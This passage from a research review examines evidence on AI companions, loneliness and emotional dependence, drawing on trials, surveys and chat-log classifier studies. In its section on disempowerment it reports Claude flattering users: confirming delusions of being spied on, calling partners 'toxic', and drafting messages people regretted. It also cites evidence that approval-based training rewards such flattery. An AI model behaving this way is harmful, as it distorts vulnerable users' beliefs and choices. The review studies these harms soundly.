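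However, people were randomly assigned to the topic groups, so those groups can be compared. Among people who chose their own topics, preference for humans fell by 5.4 per cent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 per cent. Among those who discussed impersonal topics, neither changed much. News about AI, or answering the same question twice, should have affected all three groups, so personal conversations probably did make people more willing to confide in an AI. Shi and colleagues think this happens because a good experience changes people's beliefs about how well an AI can support them, which makes them more likely to turn to it next time.

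A stated preference doesn't necessarily indicate dependence. In the March analysis, people who discussed personal topics were less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics. Someone may find ChatGPT useful for discussing an argument she had with her sister, but not miss it when it is unavailable. It would be more worrying if she then stopped phoning her friends, but the question about preferences doesn't measure that.

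### Relief after a chat and loneliness weeks later

The most favourable results come from very short experiments. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes on one of several activities and measured how lonely they felt before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
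| Talking to an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did. Its advantage over YouTube was less than 4 points, and the groups were small and had different starting scores. De Freitas and colleagues recruited 601 people and excluded about half for failing a comprehension check, although the results were similar with those people included. The result for the group meant to believe the AI was human is the hardest to interpret, because 63 per cent of its members saw through the deception and were left out of the analysis.

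In a second experiment, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week, while a control group only answered a short survey. Loneliness fell after the conversations, but more people dropped out of the chatbot group (23 per cent) than the control group (14 per cent). If those who left were the ones who disliked the chatbot, the results would overstate its benefit. De Freitas notes in his later review that the benefit lasted through the week but didn't grow from day to day.

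Longer trials with a non-AI comparison have mostly found no lasting reduction in loneliness. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ clearly in loneliness or the quality of their social lives. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so it can't rule out modest benefits or harms.

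Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported that it had affected their relationships more. They call this a possible cause for concern, but most of the reported effects were positive, and the effects didn't show up on a separate questionnaire about social health. Participants weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as more or less human, so enthusiasm for it may have inclined some people both to see a mind in it and to credit it with improving their friendships.

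*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a University of British Columbia trial in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another first-year student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal, although students were in a less negative mood after texting it than after writing in the journal.

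Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the students' messages did, so a lack of sympathy doesn't explain why it failed. However, people expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards another student, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can look after someone else. Another explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details to stay in touch. Students in this group had also met briefly in the laboratory before texting, which gave them an advantage over Sam unrelated to the quality of the conversation.

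At least one longer trial had a favourable result. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students who weren't, and felt more connected to their university. The comparison group had no substitute activity, so some of the benefit could have come from taking part in a programme that was supposed to help.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

Researchers can also take a chatbot away from people who already use one, rather than give people one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants.

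Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. People in this group also saw others in person more often and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing didn't clearly improve. They worked about as many hours as the control group. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey.

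These participants mainly used ChatGPT to get things done rather than for company, and only 3 per cent of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A worker who asks ChatGPT instead of a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet also misses hearing about the colleague's weekend. If AI displaces human contact this way, a rule that applies only to companion apps wouldn't cover it.

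The effect on loneliness was small and could partly reflect expectations. People knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, and those giving it up for a fortnight may have decided to see more of their friends. Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI for one day to make the groups' experiences more alike, but this is much less demanding than giving it up for a fortnight.

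The trial also helps interpret the link between heavy use and loneliness that Fang and colleagues found. Participants who used ChatGPT most each day did not benefit most from stopping, although they should have if long daily use made people lonely. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, which could mean that AI gradually displaces other people as it becomes part of someone's routine. Participants estimated their own daily use, which people often do poorly, so the evidence against an effect of heavy use is only moderate.

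### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or nothing | Lower straight after AI |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | A short daily survey | Lower after AI |
| Li | 2 weeks | A student or a journal | Same as the journal |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Lower without AI |
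| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder version | No clear difference in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | No clear difference |

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers asked about loneliness. If talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness only until the next day, researchers who ask straight after a conversation will find a benefit, while those who ask about life in general two weeks later will find none. In Li's trial, Sam improved students' mood after a conversation but left their loneliness unchanged on day 15. Li told 404 Media, a technology news site, that people do feel better if you ask them right after the interaction.

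The comparison group explains more of the difference in results than the length of the trials does. The favourable studies include the six-week student trial as well as the shortest ones, and only a trial that compares a chatbot with another student can show the chatbot doing worse than one. A chatbot does better than sitting alone for 15 minutes, about as well as a journal or word games, and worse than a fellow student. Which comparison matters depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. A student in a hall of residence might talk to a neighbour, while a widower who can't sleep at three in the morning might lie awake.

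The comparison group also helps explain why the trial by Zhao and colleagues found harm when others did not. Ten minutes with Replika takes little time away from friends, especially if the alternative is ten minutes of word games, but losing an assistant that you consult all day changes whom you ask for help. Guingrich and Graziano's trial was also far too small to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations.

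The largest gap in this evidence is in who was sampled. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of UK adults, most of whom had no particular wish for an AI companion, and few of Li's students were very lonely to begin with. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of that study, thinks companions might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recruited people who already had AI companions, but asked them to talk once a week to a generic chatbot to which they had no attachment.

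A trial that randomly paused access to people's own AI companions would come closer to measuring emotional dependence, but it would have trouble recruiting the most dependent users. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone in love with a chatbot would probably refuse that offer.

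## Surveys of people who use AI for company

Surveys can reach some of the people trials miss, because someone who loves a chatbot can answer a questionnaire without giving up the chatbot. They also give the best estimates of how many people use AI for company.

### How common it is

Recent surveys give very different totals for how many people use AI for company. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 2,028 UK adults, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) covers 2,000 UK adults surveyed in December 2025. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and its *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed in autumn 2025.

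| Survey | People | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | UK adults | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK adults | The same, weekly | 8% |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK adults | The same, daily | 4% |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Regular users in the UK | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
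| Oxford Internet Institute | Regular users in the UK | Meaningful conversation, at least occasionally | 25% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults under 30 | Emotional support or advice | 20% |
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Pew Research Center | US teenagers | Emotional support or advice | 12% |

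The UK may really differ from the US, but the questions probably explain much of the gap. The Oxford survey counted talking through problems and asking for help with decisions as personal support, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to accept a job offer could have said yes. Its percentages are also of regular users, while Pew's are of all adults. About half of US adults use chatbots, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature. Pew's 10 per cent of adults is therefore about 20 per cent of users, which is closer to the Oxford figure.

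JCOTS also gives 14 per cent as the share of US adults who use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, apparently by adding Pew's figures of 10 and 4 per cent. That double-counts anyone who does both, so the true figure is between 10 and 14 per cent.

The figures for teenagers differ even more. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US charity, in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. In a Pew survey from the same year, only 64 per cent used chatbots of any kind. The two organisations almost certainly meant different things by their questions.

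The same people can describe their use of the same chatbots differently depending on how a question is worded. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8 per cent chose companionship when they had to pick one main reason for using it, but 51 per cent used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in their own words. The first question misses people who came for entertainment but kept using the chatbots for company. The second may include people who were only role-playing, since Character.AI users often act out stories in which "boyfriend" may be a character.

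### Lower well-being among people who want company

*Nature Human Behaviour* published this study in August 2026. Its main finding is that people who used chatbots mostly for companionship reported lower well-being on six questions about topics such as mood, loneliness and life satisfaction. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships.

However, only about 133 participants had chosen companionship, and the size of the gap depended on what the researchers adjusted for. The gap was less than half as large when they adjusted for how many friends and relatives people could confide in as when they adjusted for how intensively people used chatbots. People with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and had lower well-being anyway, so some of the gap is probably a selection effect.

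Intensive use was associated with higher well-being across the whole sample, but the way intensity was measured may partly explain this. Besides time, the scale includes a question about whether people are proud to tell others that they use character chatbots, and happy, confident people are more likely to say yes. The link disappeared when Zhang and colleagues analysed the smaller group of people who had donated their chat histories.

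Their result on self-disclosure attracted the most attention. Confiding in a friend usually goes with feeling better, but among people who used chatbots for companionship, those more willing to confide in the chatbots had lower well-being. This pattern appeared when the researchers identified companionship users by their main reason for using chatbots, but it wasn't clear in the much larger group they identified from people's own descriptions.

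People in distress also have more to confide, so the unhappiest people might confide the most. In the donated chats, about 61 per cent of the conversations with a lot of self-disclosure were about emotional distress, and 18 per cent were about suicidal thoughts. The survey measured everything at the same time, so it can't show whether confiding in a chatbot made anyone feel worse.

Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026), the university's account of the study, goes further, reporting that users with few offline contacts felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots, although nobody measured their loneliness before and after. It also links intensive use to poor well-being among people with small social networks. But in the preprint's figures, intensive use was associated with higher well-being, and more strongly so among people with fewer close ties,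 as one would expect if chatbots supplement limited human contact. The number of close ties made no clear difference to the association between companionship use and well-being.

### The same users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, probably including most of those in the earlier study, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They tested two ways chatbots might lower well-being. One is that heavily engaged users stay engaged, and the continued use makes them feel worse. The other is social displacement, in which users feel worse because they see less of other people.

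Researchers estimate an indirect effect like this by multiplying the links in the chain. For the second pathway, with all measures in standard deviations, the calculation is:

link from chatbot use to time with people × link from time with people to well-being = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If both links are causal, someone whose chatbot use is one standard deviation above average will have well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower because they see less of other people. That is a few hundredths of a point on the study's seven-point scale. The indirect effects through continued use were also small, at −0.02 to −0.03. Use at the start had no clear direct effect on well-being a year later.

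The estimates don't support the abstract's claim that the lower well-being is mainly due to less time with other people. Time with others accounted for about −0.02 of the link, while −0.05 to −0.06 was not explained by it. The larger part could be due to chance, but that possibility doesn't show that it is zero.

A bigger problem is that the data on well-being, chatbot use and time with people all come from the follow-up survey. Suppose a woman becomes depressed ten months after the first survey. She stops going out, talks to her chatbot every evening and reports low well-being, so her answers fit both pathways even if the chatbot did her no harm. Adjusting for her well-being at the start doesn't help, because she wasn't depressed then. The first survey also didn't measure time with other people, so participants who saw little of others at the end may always have seen little of them.

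Zhang and colleagues tried to address part of this problem by simulating how much people had used chatbots between the two surveys. The link between use and lower well-being remained, but it was weaker when the simulated use more closely resembled use at the start. This is consistent with recent use doing the most harm, but also with people turning to chatbots when they already feel bad. Three or more surveys that measured everything each time could show whether use or well-being changed first.

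The study also lost 63 per cent of its participants. Most of them had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them. About nine in ten of those the researchers could still contact answered, so refusal was a minor problem. However, the people who returned had been less happy at the start, less engaged with chatbots and more likely to be single than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but the adjustment can't show what happened to the heavy users who dropped out.

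Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the other 331, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who were more engaged at the start were more likely to use chatbots for company later, whatever their original reason for using them. A survey of new users would therefore miss some of the people who eventually form a bond.

### Whether loneliness comes first

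In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) came closer to separating cause from effect by surveying adults four times over a year. In total, 2,149 people from the UK, the US, Canada and Australia took part, and 979 completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent of respondents had used chatbots socially in the past four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions.

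People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. This suggests that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other, but the second finding relied on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more later, but greater chatbot use didn't clearly predict feeling less connected.

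The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. The broader measure may change too slowly to reveal harm within four months, since a few evenings with a chatbot could make someone feel isolated without ending any of their friendships. The result from the single question may also have been a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI, but finds the possible effect of AI on loneliness more surprising.

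The researchers also asked about major life events, such as moving house or a break-up. Break-ups tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the results. Other causes, such as a gradual decline in mental health, remain possible. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions. Pooling studies makes such a link more certain but can't rule out causes that the original researchers didn't measure.

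### What users say they gain

Many people who use AI for company say it helps them. When Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users how chatbots had affected them, many described emotional support, better moods and less loneliness. Others mentioned spending too much time on them, becoming dependent or withdrawing from people. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a study of Reddit posts and interviews with 21 Replika users, who valued the app for reducing loneliness and always being available, though some found it addictive. De Freitas and colleagues found similar praise in reviews of companion apps.

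These reports deserve weight because users know better than anyone else whether a conversation comforted them. The reports are less reliable about what would have happened without the AI. A man who has spent a year talking to Replika can't know whether he would otherwise have joined a choir. People who gave up on an app after a week may also be less likely to review it or agree to an interview.

A chatbot may be good company without making someone less lonely in general, which could explain some of the disagreement. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed survey answers from 467 adults in the US and UK who used AI socially, for an average of about five and a half hours a week. They sorted these users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected in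 the relationship, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Some trials found a similar pattern over time, with relief after a conversation but no lasting fall in loneliness.

About three-quarters of these users named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion. People could form a close bond with the AI without believing that it had feelings. Many users might therefore already accept that the chatbot is only software before anyone reminds them.

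### Whether to call it addiction

Researchers disagree about whether the most dependent users are addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that some are. They distinguish people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion and people who can't stop asking questions. In their account, chatbots are addictive because users can get almost exactly what they want with very little effort. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that the study covered 334 online posts and comments. Users wrote that chatbots had taken over their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to stop, both of which match criteria for behavioural addiction. But the posts can't show how common such problems are, and nobody examined the people who wrote them.

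De Freitas prefers the term "attachment". According to a Harvard summary of his work, he distinguishes secure attachment, which can be beneficial, from dysfunctional attachment, which can cause anxiety. On this view, a strong bond isn't evidence of a disorder, since someone who feels calmer after talking to an AI companion and then gets on with the day would be securely attached.

Existing questionnaires are poorly suited to measuring emotional dependence on AI. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, found eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence on AI, but only three measured it as an emotional bond, while the other five used addiction frameworks. Many scales come from research on smartphones or social media, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful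 tool. For example, a programmer with a deadline and a widow who talks to her chatbot every night might both agree that they would struggle without AI, but the programmer could switch to another model that wrote equally good code, while the widow might find a replacement useless.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests a way to test whether the widow's problem is distinct. It proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for difficulty adapting when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, but presents this as a hypothesis rather than an established syndrome. To support the hypothesis, researchers would have to show that this difficulty predicts lasting distress or disruption to daily life better than three simpler explanations: the strength of the bond, general dependence on AI, and ordinary sadness at losing something valued. An existing 15-item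 scale, developed with 1,259 people, measures closeness to an AI separately from its use in place of human contact, but a high score on either doesn't establish that the person can't adapt.

A study could follow users of AI companions for several months before and after a company retires their model, and offer them an equally capable replacement. If they were upset but recovered within weeks, ordinary loss would explain their reaction. If some couldn't adapt and kept missing work or avoiding friends long after equally attached users had recovered, that would support the proposed syndrome. To show addiction, researchers would need evidence from before the retirement that people had repeatedly tried and failed to cut down, and had kept using the model despite harm to their work, sleep or relationships. They should also measure wanting and liking separately, to check whether people who can't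 stop still enjoy the conversations.

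## Evidence from chat logs and user posts

Chat logs include heavy users who might never join a trial. But chatbot companies hold most of the logs, and to protect privacy they analyze the conversations with software instead of having people read them. Most figures from chat logs therefore depend on a classifier, a program (here usually a language model) that sorts conversations into categories.

### A few users account for much of the emotional use

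Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations alongside the MIT and OpenAI trial. They used 25 classifiers, each designed to detect one emotional cue, such as a lonely remark from the user or a pet name from the chatbot. They focused on heavy voice users, selecting anyone who ranked among the 1,000 most active users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on any day of the study.

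About 6,000 of these heavy users spoke mainly English, and even among them, most almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Only the top tenth of users showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues picked these users for their heavy use, so the results don't show how common emotional conversations are among ordinary users.

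In the logs, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers three to ten times as often as typed ones. This is most likely a selection effect, in which people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud, rather than a sign that a human-sounding voice draws out people's feelings. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, those who used voice showed no clear increase in emotional cues.

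Phang and colleagues followed the heavy users for up to three months. Most changed little or became less emotional in their conversations, while a small group became more so. The reason can't be determined from the logs, because OpenAI doesn't know whether someone in that group had just lost a job or a parent. A survey suggests that the classifiers measure something real. Among about 400 people whose answers Phang and colleagues could match to their conversations, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

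### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for all ChatGPT users, including the 0.15 per cent figure for emotional attachment that Bengio and colleagues cite. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week but doesn't update the estimates. The last column of the table applies the 2025 estimates to an audience of that size.

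| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 900 million people will include many who are suicidal or psychotic.

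Rare conditions are hard to count accurately. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are dependent on a chatbot, and a classifier catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, which adds 999 people. The measured rate would be 0.19 per cent when the true rate is 0.10 per cent, and more than half of the people flagged would not be dependent. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

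If 0.15 per cent of users are strongly attached, a trial of 1,000 ordinary users will include only one or two such users, too few to affect its average.

OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80 per cent. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies. Across all the mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of the replies they rated. OpenAI didn't report whether users became less dependent.

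### Signs of dependence in donated chats

Researchers outside the companies can study chat logs if users donate them. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, used conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier project. They removed 41 transcripts that were only role-play, because a character's despair is weak evidence of how the user feels, and kept 114 transcripts from 110 people.

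They looked for 14 behaviours that may indicate "emotional overreliance", by which they mean reliance that is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. This is closer to emotional dependence than to accepting wrong answers. At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2 per cent of the conversations, but only 9.8 per cent of users' messages. Signs of harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5 per cent of the conversations.

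The 63.2 per cent isn't a rate of dependence, because someone who turns to Replika for comfort several times after a bad week could show one of the behaviours and stop the week after. Nguyen and colleagues found that no single behaviour reliably went with harm and that combinations mattered more, for example when a distressed user also deferred to the chatbot and had few other people to turn to. They recommend that companies respond to such combinations rather than to isolated remarks.

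The harm figure rests on 12 conversations, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent. The donors may also differ from other users, since people ashamed of their chats are unlikely to share them. Many of the records are also too short to show a habit forming. Of the 63 donors in the wider collection whose files had usable dates, half had histories that covered about two and a half hours or less.

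Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could recognise the behaviours as human readers had. Freely downloadable models did so satisfactorily for 12 of the 14 behaviours in at least one set-up. That is promising, because researchers can run such models on their own computers without sending private conversations to a company. But reporting the best of several set-ups overstates performance if some of its success was luck, and the examples of a few behaviours came from very few people.

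### Three ways a chatbot can disempower its user

Chat logs can also reveal people relying too much on a chatbot's judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three forms of situational disempowerment, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The first is a false belief, as when a chatbot convinces her that the forest is only scrubland. The second is an inauthentic value judgment, which could happen if the chatbot pressured her into putting economic growth before nature when those aren't her real priorities. The third is an action against her own values, such as using the chatbot to write a public comment that misstates her position.

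Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls which medicines a patient can get and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The potential for disempowerment is always there, but it does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interests. Similarly, someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to his brother hands over a personal decision, but he loses nothing if the message says what he meant.

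One version of Claude removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorting reality, for instance, meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or made up information. Sharma and colleagues also rated users' vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or isolation, and looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. To show what small percentages mean, they imagined a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

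100,000,000 × 0.076% = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for distorting reality

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorting reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | About 300,000 |
| Actual distortion of reality | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actual distortion of actions | 0.018% | 18,000 |
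| Actual distortion of value judgments | None found | – |

Severe potential to distort users' value judgments or actions was less common than severe potential to distort their perception of reality, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

The scaling example assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, but Sharma and colleagues expect large differences. About 40 per cent of the conversations with Claude concerned software development, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people used mainly to discuss their private lives would therefore have a higher overall rate, even if it gave the same replies as Claude. The example also counts conversations rather than people, so one person who has three such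 conversations in a day counts three times.

Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too readily with what users already believed than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. In some of the worst conversations, people described ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, as evidence that someone was spying on them. Claude confirmed their suspicions, then confirmed the larger claims they returned with. In conversations about value judgments, people asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude told them that a partner was "toxic" or that they should leave. In conversations about actions, it often wrote complete messages for people to send to someone they were dating, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait.

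### How much of the potential became harm

Sometimes the harm was visible in the conversation itself. Some people sent a message Claude had drafted, regretted it at once and came back to say "it wasn't me". Others adopted a conspiracy theory and ended a relationship or confronted someone because of it. Most of this second group still held the belief when the conversation ended.

Sharma and colleagues looked for actual harm in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm. They consider their figures for actual harm a likely minimum, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot, and people who still believe something false don't know there is anything to report.

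False alarms could also make the figures too high. When Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier's ratings with those of human readers, more than 95 per cent fell within one level of each other. But the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated every moderate case as severe could get the same result. The classifier also can't check what happened outside the chat. Possible distortions were most often about what another person thought or felt. If a woman's husband really does control her money and read her messages, a chatbot that calls this abuse may be correcting a false belief rather than creating one.

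Another limit is that Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation on its own, so they couldn't see whether someone who asked what to text on Monday asked again every day that month. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety risks that also become apparent only across several conversations, and introduces short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, but not emotional dependence.

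The study provides some evidence on whether attachment makes people rely too much on a chatbot's advice. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. But people have more chances to both express affection and mention a regret in a long conversation, so length could produce this pattern even if attachment had no effect. Researchers could check this by comparing conversations of similar length.

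### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, and found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true of all three forms of disempowerment and fits the theory that training on short-term approval encourages flattery.

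Users still gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief. They gave ratings well below average when they had acted against their values or judgment, probably because they had noticed the mistake. A company that trained its model on ratings would therefore learn about messages people regretted sending, but not about false beliefs they still held.

The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, then used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as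 replies picked at random. Training with this preference model would therefore do little to reduce disempowerment, though it might not make it much worse.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, whereas a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once. People also discussed more personal topics as the year went on, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate increased within those topics too.

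Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. Better models could also produce such a rise while the number of harmful conversations stayed the same. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 40 have potential for disempowerment and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a new model halves the number of complaints, users will rate only 800 conversations, and the same 40 will make up 5 per cent of them instead of 4. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't check the trend in a random sample.

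A later study suggests that the problem persisted in some kinds of conversation. Anthropic sampled conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000, or 6 per cent of those it kept, in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to results quoted on a programmer's weblog (Willison, 2026). Anthropic counted a different behaviour from the one Sharma and colleagues measured, so the two studies together don't show whether the trend continued.

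Anthropic and OpenAI have published classifier instructions that other researchers can use, but outsiders can't check the companies' figures because they can't run those classifiers on the same conversations. The companies also decide which results to publish, and high rates of harm could damage their business.

### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

People's reactions to losing a chatbot are direct evidence about emotional dependence, which is defined partly by distress at an interruption. People often describe these reactions in public, so researchers can study them without a company's permission. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company changed, restricted or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. Eleven were withdrawals, such as the closure of the companion app Soulmate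 and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025. Others limited how long people could chat or what they could talk about. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of the changes, so measures meant to protect users can also distress them.

Do and colleagues had enough data to analyse 19 of these events. They applied classifiers to 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums, and compared the 90 days before each event with the two weeks after it. To account for mood changes unrelated to companions, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant. The table shows how the odds that a post expressed each kind of distress changed when an event began. The last two columns show how much larger the increase was after certain kinds of event.

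| Distress in posts | Average event | Extra increase if users lost something that sustained the relationship | Extra increase if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

A dash means Do and colleagues found no sufficiently clear effect. Practical help included letting people export their conversations or keep using an older model for a while.

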